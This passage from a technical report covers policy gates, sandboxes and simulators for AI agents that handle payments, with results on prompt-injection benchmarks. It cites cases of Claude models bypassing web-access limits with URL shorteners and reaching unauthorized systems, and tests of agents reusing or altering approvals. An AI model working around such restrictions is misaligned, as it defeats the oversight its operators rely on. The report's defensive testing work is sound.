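|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
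| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, an operating system feature that limits what a running program can change, accounted for the drop from 36 successful attacks to 9, so the four roles alone don't explain the final result. It also caused all the false refusals. For example, it blocked work in a temporary folder that the gate had allowed. Jing's model of the sandbox first refused 11 of the 54 legitimate tasks (20.4%), but five of these only read information, and the real sandbox would have allowed them. That left six false refusals (11.1%).

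The 7.7% also comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The rates are similar, but none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed was among those five. A separate comparison gives firmer evidence that the sandbox matters, because switching it off let 45 of 88 previously blocked or ineffective attacks run.

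Jing's main figures count every "ask" verdict as if the action went ahead, as would happen if the agent approved its own requests. They therefore don't measure how much a careful human approver would help. Counted this way, the final setup still permitted 23% of the openly dangerous operations.

For comparison, Jing tested three models without a gate, giving them only a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones.

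| Protection | Disguised actions permitted | Legitimate tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Prompt only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| Prompt only, GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Four roles and a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The samples differ, so the exact gap is uncertain. The scoring is also harsh because it counts a request for confirmation as permission, and GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. Still, the models were inconsistent as well as permissive, with all five answers to the same case agreeing only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

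Separating the approver from the executor works only if the agent can't reuse an approval or alter what was approved. An early version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid only once raised this to 100%. Having the executor confirm that the approved file hadn't changed raised the share of blocked alterations from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing found both weaknesses by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

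The study used one computer and excluded collusion between agents. It supports separating an agent from the code that checks it, but it doesn't test whether one agent can safely approve another's work.

R3 depends on a complete history, but Jing found that log entries disappeared when several processes wrote to the log at once. The loss was 9.66% with two processes and 31.32% with eight. Making the processes take turns eliminated the loss in later tests, although each entry took about 4.5 times as long to write. If the distributor's log had the same fault, it could lose the only evidence that a manager had changed a supplier's bank details, and the gate would then let that manager approve the next payment.

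## What a policy simulator must test

The log in Jing's experiment lost entries only when several processes wrote to it at once. Reading the rules would not have revealed that fault. A policy simulator can expose such faults before they cost money. It runs proposed actions or whole tasks against the constraints without real effects and reports what would happen. Proofs about the rules cover every possible request, but they don't test the facts, the approval process or the agent.

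### Building the simulator

The simulator starts with a copy of the company's records, including the ledger, orders, delivery receipts, supplier register and sanctions lists. Staff can replace names and account numbers, but the copy should keep the awkward features of real data, such as duplicate suppliers and invoices a few cents over a limit. The simulator has to restore the same copy before each run, or orders from one run would count toward R2's total in the next.

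Stand-in tools accept the same calls as the real ones but change only the copy. One way to build them is to replay recorded outputs. *Firefly* (2026) describes a way to generate practice data for agents in which a stand-in tool returns the recorded output when a call exactly matches an earlier one. If the call differs in a minor detail, such as the file format requested, a language model adapts the recorded output. If the call is unlike any in the records, the tool returns an error.

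Replayed answers work for lookups but not for payments. If the agent paid the same invoice twice, a replaying tool would confirm both payments, and later lookups would still show the invoice as unpaid. The stand-in payment tool must update the copied ledger. It should also fail as the real bank connection does, for instance by timing out after making a payment but before confirming it.

A controllable clock lets a tester cover R5's 30 days in seconds. The gate, the monitor and the tools must all use this clock. If the gate uses the server's clock instead, a waiver that should have expired in the simulation may still apply.

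Each simulated employee and agent needs a separate login with its own role and history, because R3 depends on who changed which record. The history of Tom's test account, for example, should already include the address he corrected in March.

Most simulated approvers can be short scripts that approve after two hours, reject, never answer, or approve and then withdraw the approval. A language model can play a manager who asks questions, but it adds another source of error. Sankar and colleagues used a model to simulate the screen on which customers confirm a change, and a later audit found that the model had sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent.

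*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, keeps its simulated user the same for every agent it tests. The opening request is fixed text. The model that writes the later replies receives the conversation so far and some private background on the task, but not the agent's tool calls or their results. A simulated manager should likewise see only the approval screen.

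The simulator should run the real gate, with the same code and settings as in production, since a simplified copy could pass tests that the real gate would fail. The tester can first check that the simulator reproduces the gate's past decisions. Sankar and colleagues' replay reproduced all 7,720 decisions from their live runs. Yu and colleagues found one call that the live gate had allowed but their rules refused on replay. Such a mismatch suggests that the replay and the live gate differ in some fact or setting.

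Finally, each case needs an expected verdict. The rule's owner, or someone else who hasn't read the code, should write it from the policy. If the developer produces the expected verdicts by running the rules, every test will pass, even if the rules are wrong. Independent verdicts can be wrong too. When Yu and colleagues added two rules to fill gaps in their handwritten set of retail rules, the measured violation rate under the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the gate hadn't changed.

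### Keeping the simulation separate from real systems

A simulation can have real effects if it is set up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs with internet access. The company found the fourth case only after searching those runs.

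At the distributor, one wrong address in the stand-in bank's settings could turn a test payment into a real one. The simulator should therefore hold no real passwords, and its network should block connections to the real bank, email server and suppliers. A tester can check the block before each session by trying to connect to each of them from the agent's machine.

The simulation should also look real to the agent, because an agent that believes nothing is at stake may behave differently. *Simulation and Dry-Run*, the documentation for ai-tool-guard, a library that checks tool calls, describes a mode in which every tool returns a placeholder marked `dryRun: true` instead of running. This is safe, but the agent can see that nothing happened, and it doesn't get results it may need for later steps, such as a payment confirmation.

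### Single actions, recorded work and live agents

A tester can use the simulator in three ways.

| Use | What the tester supplies | What it can find | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proposed actions | One call, the facts and an expected verdict | Wrong limits, missing rules, mishandled missing facts | Whether an agent would ever make the call |
| Replay of recorded work | Past calls in their original order | Rules that block legitimate work | What the agent would have done after a refusal |
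| Live agents in a simulated firm | A task and the starting records | Repeated calls, split orders, other routes, unfinished tasks | How often such tasks come up in real work |

Tests of single actions take the least work. The gate gives the same verdict for the same inputs, so one run per case is enough, and the developer can rerun thousands of cases after every change to the rules. Writing the expected verdicts takes longer. R1, R2, R3, R4 and R6 can each be satisfied, broken or undetermined for a given payment, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or about eight hours of writing at two minutes each. The distributor could start with the combinations in which one rule would send the payment for approval and another would refuse it.

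Live tests are slower and more expensive because a model has to work through each task, and its behavior varies from run to run. The distributor should reserve them for questions that depend on the agent's choices.

### A test plan for R1 to R7

The plan below uses the finance director's definition of related purchases, which is orders from the same supplier within 30 days. It also assumes that the gate rejects a sanctions list more than an hour old.

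| What the test covers | Rules | Case | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values around a limit | R1 | Orders of €5,000.00, €5,000.01, €50,000.00 and €50,000.01 | Allow; budget manager; budget manager; budget manager and finance director |
| Missing fact | R6 | The sanctions search times out | Refuse, giving the reason "search incomplete" |
| Stale fact | R6 | The search used a list copied 25 hours ago | Refuse until a search of the current list finds no match |
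| Order of steps | R3 | Maria approves a €6,000 payment to Kessler, then changes Kessler's address before the money goes out | Discard Maria's approval and ask Tom |
| Cumulative total | R2 | One supplier gets orders of €4,900 on March 1, €200 on March 31 and €200 on April 1 | Allow; budget manager; allow |
| Simultaneous requests | R2 | Two agents each order €3,000 of racking from one supplier at the same moment | Allow one and send the other to a budget manager |
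| Conflicting duties | R4, R5 | Day 30 ends without a delivery receipt | Refuse payment; the monitor warns staff by day 20 and records a breach at midnight |
| Absent approver | R1, R5 | The only eligible budget manager is on leave, and the invoice is due in three days | Send to the named substitute immediately |
| Rule changed midway | R1 | The first limit drops from €5,000 to €2,000 after the gate allows a €3,000 order but before the order goes out | Send to a budget manager |
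| Exception | R4 | A freight firm's waiver ends on June 30, and the agent tries to pay it without a receipt on June 30 and July 1 | Allow; refuse |
| Permitted route | R7 | A genuine supplier has moved, and its old phone number no longer works | Send to the accounts-payable manager, who can complete the change |

In the R2 case, the March 31 order brings the total to €5,100, so it needs a manager's approval. By April 1, the first order is 31 days old and no longer counts, so the total is €400. If the developer encoded "less than 30 days" instead of "at most 30 days", the gate would wrongly allow the March 31 order.

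To test simultaneous requests, the simulator should pause the first request after the gate has read the running total but before it has recorded the new order, and then send the second request. If the tester just starts two agents together, one will usually finish its order before the other begins, and a faulty gate will pass.

The distributor could also test an approval that a manager withdraws just before payment, a retry after a missing confirmation, and a case from Zhou and Zhang in which a helper agent continues a task after the main agent has changed its plan.

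Refusals that are each correct can together leave no way to finish a legitimate task, as with Nordlager's €60,000 invoice. Tests of single verdicts can't detect this fault, which is covered by the row on a permitted route. To check for it, the tester can write a script that does each task as a careful clerk would, and run it through the gate. If the script gets stuck, the rules or the approval process need fixing. If the script succeeds but the agent fails, the problem is in the agent or the information it receives.

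Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should examine both what the agent did and what unauthorized effects remain possible. An agent might go through 300 test runs without uploading a payment file because it never needed to, so the tester should try the upload directly, using the agent's login.

### Altering the rules to test the tests

The rules may pass every test because they are correct or because the tests are weak. To find out which, a tester can deliberately damage the rules and see whether any test fails. Programmers call each damaged version a mutant.

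*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes how to do this for access-control policies. Each mutant contains exactly one error, so if every test still passes, the tester knows which error the tests missed. Most mutants change an existing rule, but one kind adds a rule for a case no existing rule covers. This shows whether the tests check the default verdict.

These mutants would test the distributor's plan:

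| Altered rule | Case in the plan that exposes it |
|---|---|
| R1 allows orders "below €5,000" instead of "up to €5,000" | The order of exactly €5,000.00 |
| R2 adds up orders from the last 3 days instead of 30 | The €200 order on March 31 |
| R3 excludes people who created a record but not people who changed it | Maria's approval for Kessler |
| R4 no longer requires a delivery receipt | The invoice without a receipt on day 30 |
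| R5's monitor counts 31 days | The same invoice at midnight |
| R6 treats a search that timed out as "no match" | The search that times out |
| R7 accepts a phone call to the number given in the request | None |
| A new rule lets the agent merge supplier records | None |

The plan detects six of the eight mutants. It needs two more cases, one in which an employee calls the number on the fraudster's letter and one in which the agent tries to merge two suppliers.

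*A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) defines the mutant killing ratio as the share of mutants that the tests detect. This ratio is more informative than rule coverage, the share of rules that the test requests involve. For example, an order of €3,000 covers R1's first band but gets the same result whether the limit is "below €5,000" or "up to €5,000".

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. Since the distributor stores amounts in whole cents, changing "over €5,000" to "€5,000.01 or more" has no effect. The survey describes researchers using change-impact analysis to find such mutants, and the distributor could use Cedar's analyzer for this.

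Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Text2NGAC* that the ratio also depends on who chooses the errors. They used language models to turn access-control documents into graphs of permissions, then introduced eight kinds of error into the graphs to test the program that checks them. They designed each kind of error to target one of the program's own checks.

At first, the program missed all 60 unjustified permissions that the researchers added to two of the four graphs. Its tests came from the policy's sentences, and no sentence mentioned those permissions. After they required every permission to cite a source sentence, the program caught 915 of 918 errors. The other three affected one permission that the program had already flagged as faulty, where a second error made no visible difference. Testers should therefore fix known faults before they start testing.

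Habib and colleagues then imitated mistakes that the language models had made. In one kind, a permission for a single field, such as a patient's ID number, became a permission for the whole patient record. The program caught only 11 of 120 such errors because the broader permission was still well formed. A trial check that compared each permission with its source sentence caught 114, but also sent 2.3% to 5.3% of the correct permissions for review.

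The distributor could make the same mistake by letting an agent edit a supplier's whole record, including the bank account, when it needs to edit only the address. The best mutants therefore come from errors that the developer or the rule compiler has already made, such as a reversed prohibition or a rule that checks `supplier` on a tool that takes `suppliers`.

### Replaying recorded work

Yu and colleagues found the telephone company's reversed rule with a replay that they call a preflight. They took recorded conversations of an agent working without a gate and kept the tool calls from tasks that the benchmark had scored as successful. For each pair of rule and tool, they calculated the share of these calls that the rule would have refused. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). A good rule should rarely block successful work, so a share this high suggests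 that the rule is wrong.

The same rule covered a tool that resumes a phone line, and it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, so the developer could remove the rule from the first tool and keep it on the second. Yu and colleagues flag any combination of rule and tool that refuses at least 90% of calls. A threshold of 100% would have missed the faulty combination, since two of the 49 requests got through.

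No combination reached 90% under the airline and retail policies. The highest was 83%, for the airline's confirmation rule, which refused five of six booking calls. Most refusals in these replays occurred because the agent made a second change on one confirmation, which the gate doesn't allow. One of the 40 combinations had no recorded calls in successful tasks, so Yu and colleagues reported it as unobserved instead of counting it as passed.

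A successful task may still contain a call that broke the policy, so a refusal during replay isn't necessarily a false refusal. A more serious limitation is that the recorded actions don't change when the gate refuses one. Suppose an agent paid an invoice at 10:00 and emailed the supplier about it at 10:05. On replay, R4 refuses the payment because nobody had entered a delivery receipt, but the next recorded action is still the email about that payment. A live agent might have found the receipt and paid correctly, given up, or asked a colleague to pay.

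One refusal can also distort later verdicts. If the gate stops the second of three racking orders but the recorded history still includes it, R2's total for the third order will be too high. The tester can rely on verdicts up to the first refusal in each task but should treat later ones as estimates. The replay must also use the facts as they stood at the time, including the sanctions list in force on the day of each payment.

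Google Cloud offers a simulator that administrators can run before adding a rule that denies access. It replays 90 days of access logs and lists the users and programs that would lose access they had been using. It checks only the most recent attempt by each user or program to use a given permission on a given resource. That is enough to find lost access, but it wouldn't suit payments. If an agent had made 200 payments from one account, such a simulator would check only the last one. A 90-day replay would also miss most payments that occur once a year, such as an insurance premium.

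Identity-governance software, which companies use to manage employees' permissions, runs a different kind of simulation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Policy Simulation*, a help page for software of this kind, describes a task that checks every identity for violations of a proposed policy. Such a check could find an employee who can create suppliers and approve payments but has never done both. It wouldn't show whether the policy would interrupt daily work. Running the simulation also sets the policy to inactive, so anyone who tests a policy already in force has to switch it back on afterward.

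A replay can also compare two versions of the rules, but the tester should compare them call by call. An example in the documentation for ai-tool-guard subtracts one version's number of denials from the other's and labels the new version "stricter" or "more permissive". If the new version starts refusing ten good payments and starts allowing ten bad ones, the difference is zero.

### What the agent does after a refusal

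A refusal stops one call, but the agent still has a task to finish. If the gate refuses the €12,000 payment because there is no delivery receipt, the agent might ask the warehouse for one, report the problem and stop, or repeat the same call. It might also try to enter a receipt itself, email a colleague to make the payment, or tell the supplier that the money is on its way. Records from an agent that worked without a gate contain no reactions to refusals, so the distributor has to test a live agent.

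Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows that agents sometimes work around restrictions. In some cases, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used URL-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for internal evaluations. The distributor's own tests should measure how often an agent would work around a payment rule, since these examples don't show that.

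The wording of a refusal can affect what the agent does next. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

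Agents that received the reason repeated themselves less and recovered more often, though they still completed fewer than one in ten of the refused actions. Some of those actions could never have become permissible. The five models were also fairly small, so the distributor's agent might recover more often. The distributor should test the exact messages its gate will send, because different wording could change the results.

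A live test also needs a control. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying access to agents. The notice didn't block anything, so the experiment measured whether agents would choose to stop. In other runs, the researchers hid the notice to determine whether it was the reason agents stopped.

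They also varied whether the instructions claimed that the server's owner had authorized the check. Claude Code agents treated the notice as more authoritative than that claim and stopped anyway. The distributor could test the same invoice with and without a refusal, and with and without a claim that a manager has already approved it.

To score a run, the tester should compare the company's records before and after it, and read every email and file that the agent produced. The gate's log isn't enough, because it contains only the calls that reached the gate. The agent's own summary may be wrong.

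### How many clean runs are enough

Live agents' results vary so much between runs that testing each task once can mislead. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, the largest model solved 43 tasks when refusals came without reasons but failed the same tasks when refusals included them. In 35 of those failures, the agent never received a refusal, so the added reasons can't have caused them.

A tester can calculate how much a series of clean runs proves. Suppose each run has the same probability p of containing a violation, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

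> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 runs and a violation rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Three hundred clean runs therefore support the claim that the rate is below 1%, but they don't show that it is zero. If the distributor pays 300 invoices a day, the remaining risk could still be large:

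| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 in 100 days |

If one run contains a violation, the distributor needs 473 runs instead of about 300 to support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%. It has to choose the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the figures look good will overstate the result. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, 3 of 116 changes made under their gate broke the policy. That is a rate of 2.6%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 7.3%.

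The formula also depends on how the tester chooses the runs. Three hundred runs could consist of 30 invoices tested ten times each. If the agent always handles a given invoice the same way, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10%. It is therefore better to test many different invoices than to repeat a few many times. If the runs cover ten kinds of task with 30 runs each, the bound for any one kind is also about 10%.

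After a change to the model, the prompt or the rules, the old runs no longer describe the system, so the count restarts from zero. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test, so it doesn't limit how often a fraudster can succeed by looking for a kind of invoice that the agent handles badly.

### Observing verdicts before enforcing them

A simulator contains only the situations its builders thought to include. Before the gate starts blocking payments, the distributor can have it evaluate real ones and record its verdicts while employees still make the decisions. Unlike the dry-run mode in ai-tool-guard, which stops the tools from running, this lets a payment go out if an employee approves it.

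Observation fits the first stage of the agent's rollout, when an employee approves every payment beforehand. If the agent were already paying invoices alone, the gate would only record violations as they happened. The distributor should still enforce R6 from the start, because a false refusal causes a delay but a payment to a sanctioned person breaks the law.

Employees should decide before they see the gate's verdict, or they may simply follow it. The rule's owner then reviews each disagreement:

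| | Employee approves | Employee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate would allow** | They agree | The gate may lack a rule or have a wrong fact |
| **Gate would refuse** | The refusal may be false, or the employee may have missed something | They agree |

Observation gives much better evidence about false refusals than about missed violations, because violations are rare. Suppose the gate observes 3,000 payments, only six of which break the policy, and would have refused all six. By the same calculation as before, it could still miss up to 39% of such payments. The distributor therefore still needs the simulator's test cases. It also needs the live tests, because the agent receives no refusals during observation, so its response to them remains untested.

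The finance director could switch on enforcement when the following conditions are met:

- **Violations.** Each rule has correctly refused at least one payment or test case, and the owners have resolved every case in which the gate would have allowed something that an employee rightly rejected.
- **False refusals.** Staff can handle the expected number. At 300 invoices a day, a rate of 1% means three a day, or 45 minutes of work if each takes 15 minutes.
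- **Missing facts.** The gate can get the facts it needs for nearly every payment, and someone has investigated the rest.
- **Coverage.** The observation period includes a month-end, an update to the sanctions lists and an approver's absence.
- **Deadlines.** Approvals arrive soon enough for the company to meet R5.
- **Reversal.** A named person can return a rule to observation, and the agent can't.

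The distributor can start enforcing the rules one at a time, so that if refusals suddenly increase, staff know which rule to examine. It can also use observation to test later changes. If the finance director wants to raise R1's limit to €7,500, the gate can keep enforcing the €5,000 limit while recording what the new version would have done. Once a rule is in force, employees no longer decide on the payments it refuses, so the rule's owner should review a sample of them to find any that were wrongly refused.

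## How well enforced policies work in experiments

Researchers testing gates on live agents have relied heavily on two public benchmarks: τ²-bench, with its customer-service policies, and AgentDojo, with its planted instructions.

### How the benchmarks score a run

In τ²-bench, one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The agent has the policy in its prompt and can use tools to change a simulated database. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks what the agent told the customer. The airline part has 50 tasks and the retail part has 114.

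Researchers attempt each task several times and report pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed. For a task that succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate is:

> pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A task that succeeded in three of five attempts scores 60% when k is 1, 30% when k is 2 and zero when k is 4. The published figure is the average over all tasks.

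Kang and colleagues classify 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requests the agent should refuse. An agent that never changed anything could therefore pass up to 48% of the tasks.

*AgentDojo* (2024) pairs ordinary office, travel and banking tasks with attackers' goals. It measures how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. These figures have to be read together. In the original tests, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and only 1% against Command-R+, but Command-R+ completed just 25% of the ordinary tasks.

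A run can pass τ²-bench while breaking the policy, because the scorer doesn't check every clause. Palumbo and colleagues examined 1,368 retail runs without a gate. In 17 of them, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks because a lookup leaves the database unchanged. A test that compared only the distributor's final balances would likewise pass an agent that paid an invoice on Monday and got the manager's approval only on Tuesday.

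AgentDojo's scoring can also produce the opposite error, counting a blocked attack as successful. Yu and colleagues found 11 such cases in its Slack tasks. The gate had blocked every malicious call, but the benchmark scored the calls the agent issued, whether or not they were blocked.

### NOMOS under the airline and retail policies

Yu and colleagues tested their NOMOS gate with the rules its compiler had produced. The agent, gemma-4-26B, attempted each airline task five times and each retail task four times. They measured violations with separate handwritten rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, to avoid judging the gate by its own rules.

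| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline gain of 8.4 points for a single attempt could be due to chance, but the gains for two, three and four attempts in a row are statistically significant. For three attempts in a row, success rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. None of the retail changes in task success was significant.

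With the gate, the airline agent executed only a third as many changes. It attempted 342 changes and the gate blocked 226 of them, so the drop didn't come from the agent becoming more cautious. The number of changes that complied with the policy only fell from 119 to 113, so nearly all of the drop was in changes that violated it.

The result was less favorable when Yu and colleagues reused the airline rules with another agent model, Llama-3.3-70B. The agent made fewer compliant changes (26, down from 54), but its pass rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. That is close to the 48% an agent would score by changing nothing, so much of the improvement may have come from tasks where the agent was supposed to refuse.

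A company should therefore measure the tasks that require an action separately, as Kang and colleagues do. With ToolGuard, the code guard in their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused every forbidden request in all four attempts. But on the 26 tasks that required a change, the share it completed in all four attempts fell from 50.0% to 19.2%. With PolicyGuard, their reviewing model, that share rose from 50.0% to 57.7%.

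### One "yes" for several changes

The measured violation rate depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation rule. Suppose a customer wants a later flight and an extra bag. The agent lists both changes, the customer says "yes" once, and the agent makes two tool calls. The second call is a violation if each action needs its own confirmation, but not if one confirmation covers the whole batch.

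| Violations among executed changes | One "yes" per action | One "yes" per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, gate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, gate | 6.9% | 5.3% |

About 104 of the 234 airline violations depend on this choice. The gate greatly reduces violations on either reading. However, the gain in retail runs that passed without a violation almost disappears on the batch reading, where the gate raises their share only from 47.1% to 47.8%.

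In the audit of the handwritten rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched the rules' verdicts no more often than expected by chance. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the disputed facts against the recorded tool results instead of treating either set of verdicts as correct.

When given the full policy, the model also flagged 14 changes that the handwritten rules had passed, because the changes broke clauses those rules didn't cover. The 2.6% violation rate therefore applies only to the 16 encoded clauses, and the rate for the whole policy may be higher. The baseline wrongly counts ten cabin changes that the policy permits among its 234 violations, and removing them lowers the baseline to 63.5%.

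### Other gates under a written policy

Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the share of trials passed from 58% to 98% in an early test on six selected airline and retail tasks. Palumbo and colleagues later tested all 164 tasks with three larger models and found much smaller gains, from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

The gains depend on how often agents try to break the rules. In the airline tests, FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. The success rate in those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. A researcher who chooses tasks that tempt agents to break the policy will therefore report a large improvement.

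A few simple checks can produce a similar gain. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for the airline policy by hand and tested them with gpt-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. Without the gates, 78% of its failures left the database wrong and produced no error message. The gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

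Nearly all of that gain came from the gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct, while only 5% of another gate's were. Gates added little in retail because the tools there already reject many forbidden changes. If the distributor's payment system already refuses invoices without a delivery receipt, a gate for R4 would likewise add little.

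In the table, only rows with the same letter used the same tasks, agent model and scoring.

| Test | Agent model | Gate | Safety result | Tasks passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: τ²-bench airline | gemma-4-26B | NOMOS | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes | 39.2% → 47.6% | Average run 20.1 s → 21.3 s |
| A: τ²-bench airline | gemma-4-26B | PolicyGuard, rebuilt by Yu and colleagues | Refused 173 of 347 attempted changes | 39.2% → 47.2% | Average run 20.1 s → 37.1 s |
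| B: τ²-bench airline | GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | Forbidden requests handled correctly in all four attempts: 75% → 100% | 46% → 58% in all four attempts | One model call per attempted change |
| B: τ²-bench airline | GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | Same measure: 75% → 87.5% | 46% → 52% in all four attempts | No model calls |
| C: τ²-bench airline | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | FORGE | Blocked 93 calls in 600 runs | 74.7% → 81.5% | Average run 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
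| D: τ²-bench airline | gpt-4o-mini | Four handwritten gates | Blocked 132 calls in 250 runs | 29.6% → 42.0% | No model calls |
| E: CAR-bench, an in-car assistant | Claude Opus 4.8 | Code checks and a reviewing model, by Bouchekir and colleagues | Included in the task score | 60.0% → 66.7% | 3.2 s → 19.2 s per turn |

The closest comparison across studies is GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks. The four handwritten gates raised its success from 61.2% to 71.6%, and FORGE's much larger rule set raised it from 63.0% to 77.5%. But the studies used different models to simulate customers, and Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated their GPT-5.2 test, so the extra gain can't confidently be attributed to FORGE's rules.

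These scores also don't show what happens when a gate fails. Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call through if the gate's code crashes. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a version of PolicyGuard that does the same when the reviewing model fails or returns malformed output. This prevents some false refusals in a benchmark, but at the distributor it would let payments through while the sanctions check was down.

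### Stopping attacks and finishing the work

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four groups of tasks. The resulting rules stopped most attacks, but how much they interfered with legitimate work varied greatly.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks that succeeded, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
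|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The banking figure excludes the eight runs in which the agent redirected the planted payment to a known recipient. Most of the successful travel attacks only required the agent to include a sentence in its reply, and a gate on tool calls can't block that.

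The Slack rules prevented so many legitimate tasks because they allowed the agent to act only on channels, people and links that the user had named. A typical request is to summarize an article that Bob posted, so the agent has to open a link it found by reading messages. An attacker's link reaches the agent the same way, so the rule blocks both. This problem is rarer in banking, where the user usually names the recipient or has paid them before.

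Progent, an earlier system, has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request instead of relying on fixed rules. Yu and colleagues report that in the GPT-4o tests in *Progent* (2025), generated policies cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and lowered completed tasks only from 79.4% to 76.3%. When they ran Progent on the banking tasks with gemma-4-26B, attacks still succeeded 5.6% of the time and completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%.

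Twelve of the 16 successful attacks in that rerun involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy written from the request couldn't restrict which account was paid. NOMOS refused the attacker's account for both requests, but for one of them it also refused the account on the genuine bill. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that no attacks succeeded against Progent in its tests when the policies were handwritten, so the weakness seems to lie in the generated policies and not in Progent's enforcement.

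The same rule about letters applies here.

| Test | Agent model | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: AgentDojo banking | gemma-4-26B | NOMOS | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | Microseconds per check |
| F: AgentDojo banking | gemma-4-26B | Progent, generated policies | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% | Extra model calls during each task |
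| F: AgentDojo banking | gemma-4-26B | Repeating the user's request | 46.5% → 31.9% | 79.2% → 83.3% | A longer prompt |
| G: AgentDojo, all tasks | GPT-4o | FORGE, checking where each argument came from | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | Average run 5.9 s → 7.7 s |
| G: AgentDojo, all tasks | GPT-4o | FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted input | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | Average run 5.9 s → 10.2 s |
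| H: AgentDojo, all tasks | Four models, including Claude Opus 5 | Sapien | 5% to 7% possible if an attacker controls the agent | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 | Under 1 ms per check, plus any model calls |

In test G, both the baseline and the FORGE runs also repeated the user's request. The stricter of FORGE's two rule sets stopped only slightly more attacks than the other but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed.

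### Results with newer models

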